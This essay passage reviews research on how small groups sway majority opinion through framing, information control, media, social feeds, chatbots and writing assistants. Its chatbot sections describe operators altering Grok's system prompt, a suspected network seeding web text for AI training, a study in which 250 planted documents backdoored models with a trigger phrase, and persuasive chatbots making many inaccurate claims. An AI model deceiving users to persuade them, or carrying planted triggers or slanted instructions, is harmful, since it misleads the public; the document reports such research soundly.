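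Reporting from the second row that "most people oppose the proposal" would be misleading, since only 16 people hold that as a settled view. If the rest are answering at random, that majority is fabricated. But the 54% in the first row isn't a majority of settled opinion either. The most honest report would be that 24 people are for the proposal, 16 are against it and 60 haven't decided. On Zaller's account, the 60 have real reasons on both sides, and a poll records which of those reasons came to mind.

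### What limits framing

Outside an experiment, people usually hear from more than one side. In experiments Chong and Druckman published in 2007, people read various combinations of arguments about managing urban growth or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people read it. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, while a weak argument could backfire when people also read a strong opposing one. Competition doesn't remove framing effects entirely, and it helps a side less if that side has only weak arguments or too little money to spread its strong ones.

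The effect of wording also depends on the speaker. In an experiment Druckman published in 2001, people read a statement about government aid to the poor that stressed either humanitarian duty or the cost. The emphasis changed people's opinions when the statement came from Colin Powell, the former general, but had no detectable effect when the statement came from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. A small group with a poor reputation would therefore need someone with a better one to deliver its message.

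The effects can also fade quickly. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found in 2003 that articles about campaign finance reform changed readers' opinions, but the change was gone ten days later. In later experiments by Chong and Druckman, most people who encountered opposing arguments weeks apart were influenced mainly by the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. A campaign that can choose when a poll or vote takes place can therefore try to make its argument the last one people hear beforehand.

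*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. Psychologists usually call an effect medium if it is about half a standard deviation and small if it is about a fifth. If opinion follows a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, a shift of half a standard deviation would produce a split of about 69 to 31, and a shift of a fifth about 58 to 42. Even a small effect could therefore decide a close question if the frame reached everybody.

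In practice, framing seldom changes majority opinion. The German tabloid *Bild* made a rare change in its immigration coverage, increasing its emphasis on crime by 42%. *The Impact of Media Framing in Complex Information Environments* (2025) compared this change with large surveys that followed the same people over time, and found no effect on attitudes to immigration. The estimate was precise, so the study probably didn't miss a large effect. Germans had many other sources of news about immigration, and many had probably made up their minds already. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reported an experiment during a Swiss referendum on immigration, in which arguments and party cues moved voters closer to the party they already supported, whichever way the message pointed.

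In a later reassessment of his book, Zaller kept the sampling model but admitted that he had exaggerated the importance of opinions that elites can produce in surveys. He said he had also given too little weight to opinions that elites can't easily shape, including some that people may not be able to put into words for an interviewer.

Most of these limits protect the public during a long argument, but they do much less to protect a poll, because the respondent hears one wording from an interviewer she has no reason to distrust and answers within seconds. Even if the effect is gone ten days later, her answer is already on record. Framing may therefore be enough to produce a favourable poll result, even though it is a weak tool for changing what a country believes.

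### Framing as ordinary argument

Framing is arguably just how people discuss politics. Any description of a policy has to mention some features before others, and a speaker who says that a ban on rallies threatens free speech is telling listeners what is at stake. The people who followed Powell and ignored Springer may also have used good sense about whose guidance to take. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) stress that its effects aren't inevitable, since people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

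This defence holds when the consideration is true and relevant, when opponents get a fair chance to present theirs, and when people would stand by their answer after hearing both. The rally question could meet these conditions. Someone who says no after hearing about the risk of violence may say no again after hearing about free speech, because she cares more about safety. If her answer changes with the wording, she probably needs time to think or to talk it over with others before we can learn much from it.

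The disease problem fails, because "400 people will die" and "200 people will be saved" describe the same outcome. Kahneman later wrote that Tversky had tried it on public-health officials, including some who made decisions about vaccines. They were susceptible too, and responded with "embarrassed silence" when they saw that their answers contradicted each other. They apparently didn't think the difference in wording was a good reason to choose differently.

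Polls and consultations often fail because nobody competes with the organiser, who writes the only version of the question and publishes one result. The organiser could fix this fairly cheaply by letting opponents of the proposal write a second version, giving each version to a random half of the sample, and publishing both results. In the example above, one half would report 54% in favour and the other 42%, so neither side could honestly claim a majority.

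## Controlling what information reaches people

Information control means deciding which facts and arguments reach people, by withholding, selecting or ranking them. Governments do this when they block websites, and editors do it when they choose what goes on the front page. Selection can change votes even when voters know about it and nobody lies. For a long time, some economists argued that rational voters would limit this effect by discounting what a newspaper prints if they knew it favoured one party.

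### A test designed to persuade

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can change a rational person's decision just by choosing what information to produce. Their example is a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question before a judge gives a verdict. The numbers in their example also apply to a minister and her voters.

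Suppose that 30 of every 100 policies the minister might propose are good and 70 are bad, and that voters can't tell which is which. They back a policy if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, so if they learn nothing more, they reject every policy. The minister wants every policy to pass. She has to run a pilot test on each one and publish the result, but she can design the test. She chooses a test that gives a favorable result for all 30 good policies and for 30 of the 70 bad ones.

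The test therefore gives 60 of every 100 policies a favorable result. Each of those policies is exactly 50% likely to be good, and voters approve all of them, even though they know that 70% of policies are bad and that the minister designed the test to win them over.

| What voters learn | Good policies approved | Bad policies approved | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
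| The minister's test | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| The whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The voters make as many mistakes as they would with no information, so the minister gets all the benefit of the test. She can't let even one more bad policy pass, because a policy that passed would then have only a 30 in 61 chance of being good, and voters would reject everything. More demanding voters get a better test. If they wanted a policy to be two-thirds likely to be good, she could let only 15 bad policies through, and 45 would pass in total.

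The old argument about discounting is correct about voters' average confidence. Voters end up 50% confident that each of 60 policies is good and certain that the other 40 are bad, which averages out at the 30% they started with. But each policy either passes or fails, so the minister gains by raising confidence in some policies just enough for them to pass and letting it fall to zero for the others, which would have lost anyway.

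This argument depends on Kamenica and Gentzkow's explicit assumption that the sender can't distort or hide a result once she knows it. Without that assumption, the minister would praise all 100 policies, and voters would learn to ignore her. The assumption fits an investigation that must by law be published in full. It fits a newspaper less well, since an editor can drop a story after reading it. The model also assumes that voters know exactly how the test works, but few people know that much about how their news is produced.

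### Different facts for different majorities

With several voters, the sender doesn't need to win over the same people every time. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and a proposal that will benefit one of them by 1.1 and harm each of the others by 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the one who benefits, so each expects to lose 0.3 and all three vote no. If they knew who would benefit, the other two would still vote no.

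The politician arranges an inquiry that truthfully names one of the two losers, chosen at random. If it names C, then A and B each have an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 0.05, and they pass the proposal by two votes to one. The proposal passes whichever loser the inquiry names, even though each voter's expected result from it, before the inquiry reports, is a loss of 0.3.

This resembles the chair who took $87 from three voters by assembling a new pair for each proposal, except that here the proposal stays the same and only the information varies. Each majority is shaped, in that its members expect to gain and are right to, given what they know. Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a politician who controls the inquiry never leaves a majority better off, and leaves a majority strictly worse off whenever she wins with different coalitions depending on what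 the inquiry finds. This can happen even if the voters would all agree once they knew the truth, because some may need more convincing than others.

In the example, a stricter voting rule helps because requiring unanimity would block the proposal. The three voters together always lose 0.9, so no inquiry can make all three expect to gain. In other cases, a stricter rule forces the politician to run a more informative inquiry, though it may also block proposals that most voters would be glad to have. Alonso and Câmara find that a majority prefers any supermajority rule to a simple majority when voters agree on which circumstances make the proposal better and a majority would reject it without an inquiry.

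### Rival sources

An opponent who can run her own tests does even more damage to the minister's plan. Voters are only just willing to back the 60 praised policies. Suppose the opponent runs a second test that confirms one good policy and reveals nothing about the rest. Only 29 of the remaining 59 policies are good, or 49%, so voters reject them all and the minister wins one vote out of 100. She would have won 30 by revealing everything at the start.

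In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) show more generally that greater competition tends to bring out more information, as long as each sender can choose any test, including one that builds on a rival's. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one sender with two competing senders in a laboratory. The lone sender used a noisy test, much as the theory predicts, and the receivers followed its advice. The two competing senders revealed more in total, and the first of them relied less on noise.

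The protection works only if the same voters hear both sides. A censor can prevent that by blocking one side, but voters often prevent it themselves by following only one source. Researchers have run field experiments on both censorship and voters' choice of sources.

### Lifting censorship in China

China's "Great Firewall" blocks foreign websites, including those of the *New York Times* and the BBC. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can get past it. In 2015 they recruited university students in Beijing, including 1,476 who weren't already using a tool to bypass the censors. They gave about two-thirds of these 1,476 students, chosen at random, a fast, reliable tool free for 18 months. They also spent four months encouraging some of the students with the tool to visit foreign news sites, first through newsletters and then through four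 short quizzes. The quizzes paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Another group got the encouragement without the tool, to check whether the newsletters alone changed anyone's views.

Free access alone did very little. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never used it, and *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news. Fear doesn't seem to explain this, since most students in the study used the tool to visit pornographic sites at least once, even though they knew it logged their browsing. When the censors blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 over its coverage of China's leaders, students who noticed spent more time reading it.

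The encouragement worked much better. Students who received it went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the free period ended. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news before they read it.

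The reading also taught the students about events that the domestic media had censored, made them more pessimistic about the economy, and made them more likely to want changes in Chinese institutions. SCCEI reports that they trusted the government 21.3% less than unexposed students did and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to plan to protest. Across all outcomes, the typical student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, that is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small shift that could still change the majority view on a closely divided question.

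Students might have hidden their real views from the researchers. To check, Chen and Yang asked half the sample directly at the outset whether they trusted the central government. For the other half, they hid the question in a longer list so that nobody could tell how any one person had answered. The share who said they didn't trust the government was 68.9% in the first group and 69.7% in the second, so the students were apparently being candid. Even before these students had read any foreign news, then, censorship had not led most of them to trust the government.

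Knowledge spread only modestly between students. If one student read about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simulation based on these results, Chen and Yang found that giving many more students access without encouragement would leave censorship largely intact, while encouraging all of them would eventually inform the whole student population. The simulation makes the strong assumption that the government wouldn't respond. Students in Beijing are also younger and better educated than most Chinese people, so the experiment can't show how much of the country's support for its government depends on the firewall.

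### The arrival of Fox News

Americans were free to watch several news channels, but the channels available to them varied by town. Fox News, which is more conservative than the other main television networks, began broadcasting in October 1996, and cable companies added it town by town. Much of the timing depended on business deals. By November 2000, a company that signed up early offered Fox in 32.5% of its towns, while one that signed up late offered it in 7.5%.

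DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox News than in towns that hadn't. Voting trends in the two groups had been similar before Fox News existed, which makes it less likely that the channel simply expanded into towns that were already turning Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, when a few hundred votes in Florida decided the election.

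Half a point can still mean that the channel was quite persuasive, because most people in those towns didn't watch it. Suppose Fox's arrival adds 10 viewers per 100 voters, and seven of them aren't already Republicans. If Republicans gain half a vote per 100, Fox convinced about 7% of the non-Republicans who watched. If only three of the 10 watch for long enough to count as viewers, and two of those aren't Republicans, the figure is 25%. DellaVigna and Kaplan report 3% to 8% with a loose definition of viewing and 11% to 28% with a strict one. Part of the effect came from Fox bringing conservatives to the polls rather than changing minds. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if rival sources weaken a channel's influence.

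The estimate is somewhat fragile. An earlier draft of the paper had found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the towns classed as lacking Fox in 2000 had it. With better data, the range fell to 0.26–0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu also used channel numbers to measure the effect. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and cable companies had often assigned numbers in the order in which channels joined. Watching Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of its favourable position. For MSNBC, which became a liberal channel, the estimate was close to zero but imprecise.

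They then used a model to estimate what would have happened without Fox. The Republican share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, which agrees fairly well with the other estimates. It would have been 3.59 points lower in 2004, enough for George W. Bush to lose the popular vote, and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The later estimates warrant more caution because almost every cable system carried Fox by then, leaving few places without it for comparison. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) supports the general direction, finding that between 2000 and 2020 the channel moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right and helped Republican candidates at several levels of government.

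Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a much more centrist channel would have attracted more viewers than Fox did. This suggests that Fox's slant wasn't only a way to win an audience and may partly have been a small group's choice, though the estimate depends on the same model. They also found that the news channels could influence elections considerably more if one owner controlled them all.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

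Town-level voting figures don't measure what viewers learned, which the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied directly in September 2020. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they paid 304 of 763 Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and left the other 459 to their usual habits. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. According to CJR (2022), a journalism review, the viewers reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, 92% called themselves Republicans, and the researchers had chosen people who watched less than half an hour of CNN a month.

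Even so, their views changed. PolitiFact reports that after four weeks the CNN group believed less misinformation about Joe Biden, knew more about Donald Trump's positions and was more aware that a channel chooses which topics to cover. Broockman and Kalla attribute this to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* describes this as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. It is much harder for viewers to allow for a story they don't know exists than to discount a presenter's opinions.

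The experiment shows that exposure to the other side can undo some of the effect of filtering, even among loyal viewers. The viewers were paid, so it doesn't show that they would choose such exposure. CNN selects its stories too, so viewers whose beliefs moved towards its coverage didn't necessarily become better informed.

### Ranked feeds

A social media platform seldom needs to block posts to keep people from seeing them. Its feed contains far more posts than anyone will read, so users mostly don't see the ones the algorithm ranks low. Each user also gets a different selection, and nobody outside the company can easily compare what different users see.

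The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform a newest-first feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or other important political attitudes. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

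Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected to the common conclusion from these results that feed algorithms don't affect opinion. They pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, so the comparison group wasn't getting the algorithm that Meta used the rest of the time.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, appears to contradict the Meta studies. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and they published the results in *Nature* in 2026. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views of the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change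 in the other direction.

The second result probably explains much of the conflict. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. Meta's experiments only switched the algorithm off, for people who had mostly been using it for years, so they could have missed this kind of effect. The platforms and years also differ, so X's result doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm ever changed anyone's opinions. Like Meta's experiments, the X experiment found no significant change in party identification or in hostility between the parties.

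Hostility did change in a third experiment, in which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of about 1,250 people during the 2024 campaign, without the company's help. Showing fewer posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules made people feel warmer towards that party by about two points out of 100, and showing more had the opposite effect. The experiment lasted only ten days, but it targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings, whereas switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, some of which may offset each other.

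The experiments show that whoever controls the ranking has some power over political opinion, whether or not they use it deliberately. The results don't establish that anyone at X set out to make users more conservative. An algorithm that promotes posts people are likely to react to could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

### Chatbots as gatekeepers

A search engine returns a list of sources, while a chatbot usually gives one answer that leaves some information out. The chatbot's operator can change that answer for all users by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

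Some chatbot operators have controlled what information reaches users. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instructions. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the company began publishing Grok's system prompts. In China, government rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

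These cases show that a handful of people can alter what a widely used assistant tells everyone, but they provide no evidence about whether any user's opinion changed. Experiments have tested how far a chatbot can persuade someone in conversation, which is a separate question. Users caught both changes to Grok within days, partly because the changes were clumsy. An instruction to leave out one inconvenient fact whenever it was relevant would be much harder to notice, and nobody knows how often operators have given one.

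Outsiders can also try to influence the answers by filling the web with pages for models to learn from. The leading suspect is the Pravda network, well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argued in early 2025 that the sites were probably meant for the software that collects text for AI models, because they were so awkward to use and had so few readers. This is an inference from how the sites look, and no operator has confirmed it.

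Estimates of the effect vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated such claims and 8% cited the network. The difference is partly due to the questions, since some of NewsGuard's prompts took the false claim for granted or asked for an article promoting it. Alyukov's team found that the citations appeared mainly in answers about obscure subjects that reputable outlets hadn't covered, and concluded that gaps in the available information explained them better than successful manipulation did.

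A citation also doesn't show that the pages entered a model's training data, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. Whether planted text could work through training is an open question. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. But a trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the training data, while a false political claim has to compete with everything else written on the subject. As with the minister's test, planted claims should work best where nobody has published a competing account.

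## How far advertising, party leaders and chatbots can move opinion

A small group that can't choose the question or control the news can still try to persuade people directly. In experiments, advertisements and canvassers have changed few votes, party leaders have shifted their own supporters' opinions much more, and chatbots have outperformed expert human persuaders. Whether any of these can produce a majority depends first on how close opinion already is to 50%.

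### How much persuasion a majority takes

Suppose 47% of the public support a policy, and a campaign's message raises support by 5 percentage points among the 60% of people who see it. Overall support rises by 3 points (5 × 0.6), to 50%. If support started at 35%, the same campaign would raise it to only 38%.

A campaign that starts with *s* percent support and reaches a share *r* of the public must raise support among the people it reaches by (50 − *s*)/*r* percentage points to get to 50% overall.

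| Starting support | Effect needed if 60% see the message | Effect needed if 20% see it |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| 47% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 40% | 16.7 points | 50 points |
| 35% | 25 points | 75 points |

The last figure is impossible, because only 65% of the people who see the message don't already support the policy. Small effects can therefore decide close questions but hardly matter for lopsided ones. So a group with a limited budget does best to spend it where opinion is nearly even.

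### Advertising and canvassing

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns' mail, phone calls, home visits and advertisements, and added nine of their own. The results of the combined experiments depend heavily on the kind of election and the timing:

| Election and timing | Average effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
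|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row means that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and the party label tells most of them how to vote. Primaries and ballot measures usually lack that label. (The evidence from primaries is weaker than the average suggests, since the interval includes zero.)

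Ballot measures are the closest of these to a poll on a policy. A campaign that raised support by 3.2 points among the voters it contacted, and contacted 60% of all voters, would raise overall support by 1.9 points. That would be enough to pass a measure that started with just over 48% support.

The researchers chose at random which individuals to contact, so opponents could not aim replies at the same people. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out therefore can't explain these results, though critics said this probably explained the minimal effects found in earlier research. Too many previous visits from canvassers can't explain them either, because the vast majority of voters in Kalla and Broockman's own studies had received no other visit of this kind.

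One exception is Working America, a canvassing organisation described in Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*. It ran early experiments to find out which voters responded to its visits, then concentrated on them. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. But the method takes money and skill, and it found persuadable groups in only some elections.

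Advertisements did little better than canvassers. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 experiments they ran with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of 49 real campaign advertisements, or an advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

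The researchers found little difference between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between attack and promotional advertisements, or between closely contested states and the rest, which suggests that the small average effect was not hiding large effects on particular groups. They also pointed out that if journals had printed only the statistically significant results on candidates' popularity, readers would have seen one advertisement that worked very well and three that backfired, and might have invented theories to explain why.

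Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later measured actual votes. They ran real online advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the precincts they targeted. Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects of this size could still decide a close election. If an advertisement adds 0.7 points among voters who see it, and 60% of voters see it, the candidate gains about 0.4 points.

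These experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard a great deal about both candidates, not the effect of one side advertising for years unopposed. Kalla and Broockman also leave open how much a candidate gains by taking a popular position or getting favourable news coverage.

### Following party leaders

Party labels make voters hard to move with advertisements, but they also give party leaders influence over those voters. People tend to agree with the candidates they support, but a single survey can't show whether they chose a candidate for her policies or adopted her policies afterwards. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. He found that people seldom switched to the candidate who shared their view and more often adopted the view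 of the candidate they already supported. In the 2000 US campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and his supporters moved towards the idea after the campaign publicised it.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested whether Republicans would follow Donald Trump's position on a policy in "Does Party Trump Ideology?" (2019). Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so they could truthfully tell some Republicans that he supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and those who called themselves conservatives.

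In a survey experiment, people give their opinion moments after the leader is mentioned, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary life. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard were already interviewing the same Danes repeatedly when a governing party reversed its positions on unemployment benefits and early retirement. They report in "How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World" (2021) that the party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, including those who had opposed the new position. The reversals were not randomly assigned, and the party gave reasons for them, so some supporters may have responded to the reasons.

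A party leader's endorsement has several advantages over an advertisement. Many people have no settled opinion on unemployment benefits but a firm opinion of their party. An endorsement lets them adopt the view of someone they already trust, without having to judge an argument from an advertiser who obviously wants to persuade them. It also gets repeated for free, because every news report on the policy is likely to mention who supports it.

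A leader's endorsement can also turn opponents against the policy. Suppose 40% of the public support a party, and its leader's endorsement raises their support for a policy by 10 points. Total support rises by 4 points, from 47% to 51%. But if the endorsement also lowers support by 10 points among the 40% who support the rival party, the total stays at 47% and the country is more divided. Stephen Nicholson's "Polarizing Cues" (2012) found that the rival party's leader could put people off a policy even when their own party's leader did little to attract them to it.

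Party leaders are a small group, and they shape a majority when it forms by following them, but the followers aren't necessarily foolish. In 1988, California voters faced five competing ballot measures on insurance. Arthur Lupia found in 1994 that people who knew little about the measures, but knew which one the insurance industry wanted, voted much like people who had studied the details. People with little time to study policy can reasonably rely on someone who knows more about it and wants similar things, just as patients rely on doctors.

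This defence is compatible with Barber and Pope's finding that the same kind of voter followed Trump in opposite directions, because anyone who relies on a leader for guidance will follow that leader either way. It matters more whether followers chose a leader who shares their goals, and whether they would notice if the leader stopped sharing them. People may also follow leaders in surveys because they are given little other information. John Bullock (2011) gave people both the parties' positions and a fuller description of the policy, and found that the description affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did.

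### Chatbots that argue

Most research on persuasion by chatbots measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement is 10 points higher than in a comparison group. It doesn't mean that 10 people in 100 have changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models instructed to persuade. Conversations averaged nine minutes and raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would raise it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to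 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Giving chatbots personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person, which many people had worried about, added less than half a point to their effect. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. In another test, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. A group without a large company's computers could therefore run a persuasive chatbot, though the researchers trained the second model on 56,283 conversations, which a small group might struggle to collect.

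The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since one model instructed to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models that make a great many claims also make more mistakes.

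The same research group then compared chatbots with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Both argued for positions on ten British policy issues in typed conversations. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned after two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

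| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

Of those who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

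Most of the AI's advantage apparently came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This suggests that the advantage may not carry over to speech, because people can't listen to 300 words as quickly as they can read them.

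Participants were poor at judging whether the chatbot or person they talked to was making things up. Their judgments had almost no relation to the share of their partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were about equally persuasive. The company that trains a model and whoever writes its instructions therefore have more control over the model's honesty than the audience does.

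Party loyalty seems to limit chatbots as it limits canvassers. In "Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues", Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the larger of the two effects was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland it was around 10 points. The US effect is still larger than the advertising experiments would suggest, but American voters were much harder to move on Trump and Kamala Harris than British adults were on individual policies.

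### Writing assistants

People can tell when a chatbot is arguing for a tax cut, but they may not notice the influence of software that offers to finish their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of the writers an assistant configured to favour one side. Independent judges found that its suggestions affected the opinions in the posts, and the writers' answers to a later survey also shifted towards the side it favoured.

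Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In an example from Scientific American, people writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see an AI autocomplete suggestion opposing it. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that writers' attitudes moved towards the AI's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggested words.

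On a scale from 1 to 5, half a point is about an eighth of the range. That is close to the effect of a persuasive chatbot (13.9 points out of 100) and about ten times the effect of a 2016 campaign advertisement on a candidate's popularity. The comparison is rough, because opinions of famous candidates late in a campaign are probably harder to change than opinions on a policy.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reports that biased suggestions from an AI writing assistant shifted participants' attitudes more than reading similar text did, according to the abstract reprinted by beSpacific. Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warnings did little to help. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that telling people about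 the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Writers with an assistant spent less effort recalling ideas and more on judging and developing the ideas it offered. On Zaller's account of survey answers, that should change their opinions, because the assistant supplies the considerations that come to mind. It would also explain why people who rejected every suggestion still changed their opinions, since they had read the suggestions and thought about them.

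In these experiments the researchers deliberately biased the assistants and measured attitudes soon after the writing task. The results show what an operator could do, but not that any commercial assistant has shifted public opinion or how long such a shift would last.

### From the experiment to the public

Nearly all of these experiments guarantee that people receive the message. Participants in the 2026 chatbot experiments were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking with the chatbot. Those in the 2025 study had to send only two messages to be paid but sent seven on average, so many evidently found the discussion interesting. But they had already signed up for a survey. People who ignore politics may have the least settled opinions, and they are the least likely to start a long conversation about benefits policy with a stranger's chatbot.

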